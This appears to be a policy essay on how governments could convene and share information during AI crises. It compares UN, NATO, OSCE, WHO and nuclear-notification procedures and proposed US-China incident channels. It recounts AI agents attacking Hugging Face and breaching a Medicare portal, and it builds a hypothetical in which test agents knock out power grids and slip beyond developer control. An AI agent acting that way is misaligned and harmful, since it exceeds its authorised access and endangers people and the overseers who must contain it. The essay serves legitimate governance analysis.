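António Guterres seemed more willing to act than most holders of convening rights. On 24 November he told the Council that AI was changing security faster than institutions could adapt, and called for common methods to verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But the UN has no procedure for running without a successor when his term ends, according to Wagenheim's *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls* (2026). If the post fell vacant, it might be unclear who could sign an Article 99 letter. The remaining rights would all belong to governments, including those with a company to protect.

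### Whether the body would meet before the matter was settled

An AI crisis could be fast in two ways. AI agents can act within minutes, as the thousands of automated actions against Hugging Face showed. AI could also speed up research, so that the technology changes faster than governments are used to.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss the second possibility in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, the same rate as a decade of progress in a year.

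The argument starts from the estimate that the intellectual work AI models can do is growing more than twentyfold a year, far faster than any population of human scientists could grow. Once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, total research effort would grow much faster than it does now. According to a summary of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* on the forum LessWrong, this would hold even if AI did not improve its own software, companies stopped adding computing power and efficiency gains slowed.

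At ten times the current pace, a 48-hour wait would allow as much progress as 20 days do now. The six days the Vienna Document allows for its three steps would equal 60 days. The 84 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email would equal 840 days, or about two years and four months.

The tenfold figure is open to doubt. More thinking does not make a crop grow faster or a chip factory quicker to build, and these delays limit the overall speed. If AI made most research instantaneous but could not shorten the part that now takes a quarter of the time, progress would be only four times faster. For a speed-up of more than ten, that part has to be less than a tenth of the total. AI might also design better experiments and factories, and software and mathematics need few physical tests, so a tenfold speed-up is more plausible in some fields than across all of technology.

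Even if the figure is right, it matters less for urgent meetings than it may seem. Governments already let 20 days of ordinary technological change pass every August without disaster. Faster progress is a bigger problem for treaties and official reviews, which take months or years, than for a meeting that takes two days to arrange. It would also require more meetings. If AI now caused one incident a year that deserved an emergency session, it might cause ten at the faster pace, and the same ambassadors would have to deal with all of them.

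The agents' speed challenges the fourth premise more directly. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, three days before the first public notice of it, so no deadline for a meeting would have brought governments together in time to stop it.

But for months after the attack, it remained unclear what else OpenAI's agents had done. If governments had met in late July and persuaded OpenAI to notify any affected government immediately, Australia could have learned about the Medicare breach around 12 August instead of 10 September. Future incidents may also last longer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned in September that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a "persistent botnet", a lasting network of hijacked computers. Governments would have time to meet about that, though they might not be able to do so by video.

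### Whether the meeting would change what states do

A sceptic could fairly say that in a real emergency the useful conversation is between an engineer and whoever controls the servers. The company running the agents, and the government that can give it orders, can usually shut them down without consulting anyone, and a meeting would not give most other governments that ability. Permanent members of the Security Council could also veto any resolution that criticised their own companies.

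Other governments can still disconnect their own networks, tell data centres on their territory to look for copies of the agents, and preserve records that investigators will need. None of this requires a Council resolution, but governments need reliable information to do it sensibly. They also control armed forces, and might mistake an AI accident for an enemy attack. Before Latvia's Council presidency, its ambassador said that the Council did not intend to write global rules for AI and left that to the General Assembly. Members could exchange facts in an emergency without reopening the debate over who should write those rules.

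A meeting could also do harm. If members discussed an unpatched software flaw in public, other attackers could exploit it. A frightened ambassador might repeat an accusation that turned out to be false. dpa-AFX (2026) reported that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, warned the Council in September against making decisions about AI out of fear. Closed consultations would reduce these risks but exclude any affected country without a seat on the Council.

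The fifth premise is therefore most convincing when the main danger is that governments will misunderstand each other, and least convincing when the problem is purely technical, because the Security Council's ambassadors would add little to the engineers' work.

### An invented crisis, hour by hour

In this invented crisis, AI agents that an American company is testing start to interfere with electricity networks in Latvia and the neighbouring Pskov region of Russia. Neither government knows who is responsible, and each suspects the other. Latvia belongs to NATO and the OSCE and has a seat on the Security Council, so it can use every route except Article 99. Hour 0 is 3 a.m. on Tuesday in Riga, the Latvian capital, and 8 p.m. on Monday in New York.

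| Hour | What happens | Formal step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents get into the power companies' systems | None, because nobody has noticed |
| 6 | Power fails on both sides of the border | None |
| 11 | Latvian experts identify an automated attack of unknown origin | Latvia invokes NATO Article 4 |
| 12 | Russia accuses NATO of sabotage | Latvia requests an urgent Security Council meeting under Rule 2; the Secretary-General considers an Article 99 letter |
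| 15 | | The North Atlantic Council meets |
| 19 | | The Security Council meets |
| 20 | The company recognises its own agents | |
| 26 | Russian troops leave their bases near the border | Latvia sends Russia questions under the Vienna Document |
| 30 | The company tells Washington | |
| 40 | Washington tells Latvia | |
| 44 | | The Security Council meets again |
| 60 | The company stops the last of the agents | |
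| 74 | | Russia's reply is due |
| 92 | | The Security Council could vote on a resolution, on its usual timetable |

NATO meets first, four hours after Latvia's request. This is plausible because it has met on the day of a request several times. But the company has not yet noticed anything, so the American ambassador knows no more than the others. The allies can express solidarity with Latvia and offer technical help. If they hint at Russian involvement in their statement, they will strengthen Moscow's belief that NATO is preparing a response. The Article 4 consultation makes no further progress because nobody in the room knows the cause and Russia is not there to be asked.

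The Security Council brings all the main governments together. But at hour 19, Latvia needs nine votes to get its agenda adopted if Russia objects, and the members then have little to exchange except accusations.

At hour 44 the American ambassador could tell the Council that an American company's agents had caused the failures in both countries. Russia and Latvia would hear the same explanation at the same time, in front of twelve other governments, and each would have less reason to treat the other as an attacker. This would be the most valuable result of any of the four routes, but it depends on the American government being willing to admit the cause. Telephone calls to Moscow and Riga at hour 30 would have given both governments the same facts fourteen hours sooner. If the sponsors of a resolution circulated a draft at hour 44, the two customary 24-hour waits would put the vote at hour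 92, well after the company had stopped the agents.

The timetable assumes the company finds the cause fairly quickly. OpenAI took about a week to find evidence of the July attack on its own side. If the invented company took that long, both councils could meet several times before anyone could tell them the cause. If it noticed within an hour and told all the governments affected, a meeting might be unnecessary.

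The Secretary-General would be slow to send an Article 99 letter because he has no staff inside either country's power companies and depends on Latvia, Russia and the news for his facts. Latvia has already asked for a meeting, so a letter would add authority but save little time. It would be much more useful if the agents had struck a country without a Council seat and no Council member wanted to offend Washington by raising the attack. A letter sent at hour 12 could then produce the same meeting at hour 19.

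Latvia cannot use the Vienna Document until Russian troops move at hour 26, because agents inside a power company are not an unusual military activity. Russia's reply is due 48 hours later, after the agents have stopped. Russia may not cooperate, since it stayed away from the meetings when Ukraine used the procedure in 2021 and 2022. If Latvia skipped the bilateral meeting, all the OSCE states could meet by hour 122. A meeting that late might still be worthwhile, because the troops could stay near the border long after the power returned.

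## Designs for a right to convene on AI

In the invented crisis, Latvia got two councils to meet within a day, but it couldn't oblige the US government to share what the company had found. A right designed for AI would probably have to cover information as well as meetings. As with other rights to convene, its designers would have to decide who holds it, what triggers it, which body meets and how soon. They would also have to decide whether a government or company must answer questions, and whether the public learns that someone has used the right.

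Some of these choices depend on others. An opinion is a good enough trigger for a meeting, because an unnecessary meeting usually wastes little more than the ambassadors' time. A duty to hand over information needs a more definite trigger, since whoever has the information often wants to keep it and will read a vague rule narrowly. Publicity pressures a government that would rather ignore a request, but it makes people slower to report something embarrassing. Because treaties bind governments, a company's duty to answer would normally have to come from its own country's law.

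Governments have already had to make these choices for epidemics and nuclear accidents.

### How the WHO convenes its Emergency Committee

The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can convene a committee of experts on a suspected international health emergency. The power comes from the International Health Regulations, a treaty that covers nearly every country. The process works like this:

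1. A government has 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent health event, and 24 more to notify WHO if it may be an international emergency.
2. WHO can also pick up reports from elsewhere, such as doctors or the press. It then asks the government to confirm them, and the government must send at least a first reply within 24 hours.
3. The Director-General consults the government about whether the event is an emergency. If they still disagree after 48 hours, he can go to the committee without its agreement.
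4. The government presents its view to the committee, the experts advise, and the Director-General decides.

On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It asked the Chinese authorities about them on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, convened the committee on 22 January. The members disagreed that day and the next about whether the outbreak was an emergency, so he did not declare one. He called them back on 30 January and declared an emergency that day. Between the two meetings, confirmed cases in China rose from under 600 to over 7,700.

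In January 2020 the WHO Director-General convened the emergency committee on COVID-19 easily, but the rules required a yes-or-no answer while the evidence was still thin. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting. In 2024 governments added a second level of alarm, the pandemic emergency, above the existing one. A lower level, which the Director-General could declare on weaker evidence, would have been more useful in January 2020, and an AI alarm would need one for the same reason.

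The WHO model is attractive for AI because its committee consists of experts, so no government has a veto and nobody needs to secure nine votes. But it depends on an organisation with its own specialists and a recognised right to question governments, and no such organisation exists for AI. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving WHO, which is a bad sign for a similar body dealing mostly with American companies.

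### The nuclear notification convention of 1986

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing in public until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which came into force on 27 October.

The convention obliges a government to notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and the countries that may be affected when an accident could spread radiation across a border and endanger people there. The government must give the time, place and nature of the accident "forthwith", and respond promptly when affected countries ask for more information. Every party names a contact point that others can reach at any hour. The convention does not give anyone a right to convene.

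Much of this would suit AI. The duty covers accidents at private companies under a government's jurisdiction, so the government can't disclaim them. It also applies before anyone is hurt, if a dangerous release is likely. "Forthwith" is vaguer than a deadline in hours, but it doesn't allow a government to delay until a deadline is near.

The convention lets each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons, and the first notice has to come from the government with the most reason to delay. Monitors in other countries make radiation hard to hide for long, as the Soviet government found, but an AI incident might leave no trace that other countries could detect.

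### The emergency platform and the scientific panel

António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" in 2021 and detailed it in March 2023. He wanted the General Assembly to give the Secretary-General standing authority to convene governments, UN bodies, international lenders and companies whenever a large enough shock hit several parts of the world at once. His examples included large-scale disruption in cyberspace and unforeseen dangers, so a serious AI crisis would have qualified. The platform would have closed when the emergency ended.

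This would have been close to a right to convene on AI, held by an official and not subject to Security Council vetoes. It would also have included companies as participants, whereas the Council can hear them only as invited speakers. But the Pact for the Future, which governments adopted in September 2024, did not grant the authority. It recognised the Secretary-General's role in bringing states together in a crisis and asked him to consider ways to improve the UN's response within his existing powers. A Secretary-General can therefore invite governments and companies to an emergency meeting about AI, but none of them has to come.

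The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel covers only non-military AI, and its forty experts serve in a personal capacity. It produces an annual summary of the evidence, and its co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year. A UN advisory body had recommended in 2024 that such a panel also publish ad hoc reports when new risks emerged. The Assembly gave the panel no procedure for urgent warnings, no power to call a meeting and no right to inspect a company's systems.

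Its co-chairs are still free to warn people. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, told the Council in September 2026 that AI posed "an unprecedented threat", according to Arab News, but he was there at France's invitation. The next Secretary-General could improve on this by agreeing that the co-chairs may telephone at any hour if they believe an incident threatens peace. The Secretary-General could then decide whether to write an Article 99 letter, with some expert support for doing so. This would need no treaty or vote, but it would help only if someone with inside knowledge told the co-chairs first.

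### The American and Chinese incident channel

On 25 September 2026 the White House said that the United States and China would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). They also established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The American one uses Donald Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and schedules the next exchange by November, while the Chinese one uses "AI" and schedules it in November. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)).

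Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But a week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

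Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the same day, but did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

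The channel announced in September is therefore still mostly a promise. It connects two governments whose territory is home to many of the leading developers, but neither has publicly accepted a duty to use it, and it gives other countries nothing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support alone produces "a channel rather than a process". It argues that to get further, both countries need agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

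Experts disagree about what the threshold should be. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one at the Australian Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's. Triolo's threshold would produce many more notices, most of them about minor breaches, but it might catch an agent while it was still only gaining access.

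### Proposals with a trigger and a clock

Lawfare argued in 2024 for an AI hotline between the United States and China, or an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing lines. The second option would be quicker to set up, but Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, give good reasons against it: the telephone link between the two defence ministries needs 48 hours' notice for a call, and the people at either end are not AI specialists.

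Elmgren and Koh, who work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, propose a separate civilian channel that the American and Chinese governments would use voluntarily. The trigger is a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and "requires an urgent large-scale response". They suggest that the State Department could run the American side, with technical help from the government's AI standards centre, and that the foreign ministry and the internet regulator could run the Chinese side. The channel would cover only technical facts about shared dangers, such as malfunctions, theft by third parties and loss of control. The governments would use other channels for attacks that one attributes to the other.

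That last limit would be awkward, because in the first hours nobody may know whether an event is an accident or an attack. The channel would work best when the government whose company caused the problem already knows the cause. That happened at hour 30 of the invented crisis, when the company told Washington, but Latvia would still have been left out.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding a standing dialogue to agree on definitions and notification procedures, exchange routine information and review incidents afterwards. They model it on an existing agreement under which the two countries' militaries discuss safety at sea. Regular meetings could help with the threshold problem, since officials who have discussed past incidents together are more likely to agree about a new one.

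Two other proposals are more specific about when governments should hear of an incident. *Incident reporting*, a design for the United States and China, sets a 48-hour limit. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, set out eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Under these criteria, some events trigger a response before anyone has confirmed harm. The table compares these proposals with the health and nuclear treaties and with reporting rules for developers described by Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

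| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Time limit | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Event that may be an international health emergency | 48 hours to assess, then 24 to notify | WHO |
| Nuclear convention of 1986 | Accident that may spread dangerous radiation across a border | "Forthwith" | Affected states and the atomic energy agency |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Two days | EU authorities |
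| California law | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | State authorities |
| New York law | Safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities |
| *Incident reporting* | Events including disruption of critical infrastructure for over an hour | 48 hours | The other government |
| Gomez and colleagues | Help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, or loss of developer control | Immediately | International responders |

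The starting point of a deadline can matter more than its length. *Incident reporting* counts its 48 hours from the incident. In July 2026, that deadline would have passed before OpenAI found evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In the Medicare case, it would have passed almost eight weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach.

A deadline that runs from discovery has the opposite problem, because a company can spend a long time deciding what it has discovered, as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. The health rules deal with this by also limiting the time allowed for assessment. Under the same limits, OpenAI would have had to notify someone of the breach by 15 August, three days after it knew of it and 26 days earlier than it did. The limits would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public within about three days of finding the evidence.

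### American opposition

The United States voted against the appointment of the UN scientific panel's members in February 2026, in keeping with Trump's rejection of global control of AI. A serious argument for this position is that an international right to question developers would apply mainly to American companies, and the governments using it would often be rivals of the United States or countries with no AI industry to protect. They could use it to embarrass a company, learn about its weaknesses or slow it down. If Washington then refused to take part, the body would meet without the government best able to obtain the facts.

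A right to call a meeting does not regulate anyone, however, and China and Russia can already ask the Security Council to meet about an American company. The new burden would come from a duty to answer questions. Washington has accepted a mild form of this idea with China, its main competitor, but has not publicly accepted a duty. Its position has also shifted. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and two months later he announced joint guardrails.

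This does not suggest that the United States would accept the same arrangement at the UN. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations with China can support. Other countries might more realistically ask Washington for similar bilateral agreements. Australia would have had a strong case for one after the Medicare breach. But such agreements would leave out countries with little influence in Washington, which would benefit most from an official who can raise a matter on their behalf.

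### Commercial and military secrets

A notice that explains how an AI system failed could help a rival copy or attack it. A company might lose a technical advantage, and a government might reveal what its armed forces use. The risk is greatest when the notice concerns stolen weights or an unpatched flaw, and a government will then be tempted to send a notice too vague to act on.

The nuclear convention shows that a notice can leave out a lot and still be useful. A neighbour needs to know where the radiation is going but can do without the reactor's blueprints. An equivalent notice for AI would cover whose agents are involved, whether they are still running and how to recognise them on a network. *Incident reporting* proposes sharing a little more, including a summary of the impact and a model card (a short document describing a model), and keeping the whole exchange confidential. Triolo similarly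 argues that the channel between the US and China will last only if both sides protect sensitive information.

Military AI is harder to cover. The nuclear convention did not solve the same problem, and governments seem unlikely to do better for AI. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen agreement concerns who makes decisions and contains no promise to admit accidents. A government could still tell a neighbour that an event was accidental without explaining the system behind it, but the neighbour would have to trust the claim.

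### Thresholds that nobody can measure

Nobody can yet measure how close an AI system is to escaping human control, so a treaty can't easily define the point at which governments must act. Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten cases, escalating five, issuing a lower-level alert for two and discarding three. The loss-of-control case received only an alert, although loss of developer control is supposed to trigger escalation at once. The discarded cases included an alleged plot involving the poison ricin.

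Those may have been the right answers. A developer can still be able to stop an agent that misbehaves, and police might handle a ricin plot without international help. But the researchers had time to think, whereas an official deciding whether to wake a foreign minister would have worse information and perhaps an hour. Some dangers also leave no trace with the developer. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, note that only national intelligence and investigative journalism detected certain state-run influence campaigns.

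A right to call a meeting does not need a measured threshold. Article 99 and NATO's Article 4 both rely on an opinion, and the nuclear convention leaves governments to judge how much radiation matters to their neighbours. A duty to notify does need a firmer trigger, but a short list of events would be enough. The health regulations require governments to report even a single case of smallpox, and Gomez and colleagues based their immediate triggers on that idea. "Loss of control" would be easier to apply if the list defined it as agents running on computers from which their developer cannot remove them, because an engineer can check that.

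A list would miss anything its drafters had not imagined. That is a reason to keep the opinion-based right as well, so that a government worried about something not on the list could still ask for a meeting.

### Whether formality would slow people down

Private contact can be faster than any treaty procedure. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other developers have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). An engineer at one company could alert another within minutes. A treaty that gave some warnings legal consequences could slow such contact, because company lawyers might want to approve every warning and officials might wait for the formal notice before believing an informal one.

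Formal hotlines can also fail for political reasons. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the hotline between Beijing and Washington went unanswered after the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and again after a mid-air collision in 2001. China also left the defence link unused during disputes in 2022 and 2023. A government that relied on such a line could lose contact when it most needed it.

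Careful drafting would reduce the first problem. A treaty could let a phone call satisfy the duty, with written notice to follow. It could also state that a warning is not an admission of fault, a principle the EU code already applies to incident reports. Companies could also keep talking to each other. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, treats continuous sharing and formal reporting to governments as separate activities in its slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

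Elmgren and Koh recommend civilian hosts and regular exchanges between emergencies so that a hotline keeps working through a political dispute. That would help, but a government that wants to show its anger can still refuse to answer. Countries should therefore keep other channels open, including embassies and the Security Council.

A formal contact can also be quicker than an informal one, as the slow progress of OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach suggests. The nuclear convention addresses this problem by providing for a telephone contact who can be reached at night.
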